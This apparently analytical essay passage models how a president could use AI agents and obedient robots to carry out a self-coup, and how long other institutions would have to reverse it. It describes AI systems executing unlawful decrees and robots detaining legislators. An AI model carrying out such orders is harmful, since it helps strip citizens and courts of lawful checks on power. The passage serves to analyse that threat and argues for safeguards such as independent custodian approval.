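Suppose a president uses AI agents to plan and launch a self-coup, but the soldiers, guards, bank staff and most officials are still human. At 2:00 on a Sunday morning, the agents close the legislature and the constitutional court by decree and announce 400 new appointments. They also freeze the opposition's bank accounts and cancel legislators' building passes. This takes 90 seconds instead of the day that human staff would have needed.

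By breakfast, very little of it is hard to undo. The legislators' passes don't work, but guards can still open the doors. The banks still have their records, and most of the new officials haven't reached their desks. The army's commander has to decide whether to send soldiers to the parliament.

With the numbers from the earlier model, the other institutions have about 40 days to reverse these acts. The agents' speed shortened the warning by at most one day. If the agents had also deleted the only copies of important records, raising the initial cost of reversal from 20 to 70, the window would be 15 days. That is still plenty of time for a legislature that can meet on Monday, but not for a slow court.

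The result depends mainly on the army. If its commanders back the president, the self-coup may succeed, as Fujimori's did without any AI. If they refuse, it will probably fail, as Castillo's did in 2022.

### An imagined case in which obedience is also automated

Suppose AI agents also run the payroll, the police dispatch system and the doors of public buildings, and armed robots outnumber soldiers in the capital. The president has the final say over all these systems, and none of them checks whether an order is lawful.

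The same decrees go out in 90 seconds, but this time the doors stay locked. Robots reach the parliament within ten minutes and detain its leaders. With help from their own AI, judges who are still free declare the takeover void by 3:00 a.m., faster than any court in the earlier cases. A few clerks read the ruling and want to obey it, but they cannot run the payroll or open the doors. Reversing the takeover would mean defeating the robots, which would take more than the judges and legislators could bear, so their reversal window is already closed.

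Slowing this seizure down would mainly help people with forces that the president didn't control, such as an ally with troops nearby. If it took three weeks, legislators could vote against it in the first few days, but the vote wouldn't stop the machines.

Changing whom the robots obey would make much more difference. If they needed approval from three of five independent custodians before entering the parliament, or reliably refused to detain legislators without a judge's warrant, even the 90-second version would probably fail. The president would first have to remove those safeguards, which would normally involve new contracts, software updates and changes to the chain of command. That could take months or years and give legislators and judges time to object.
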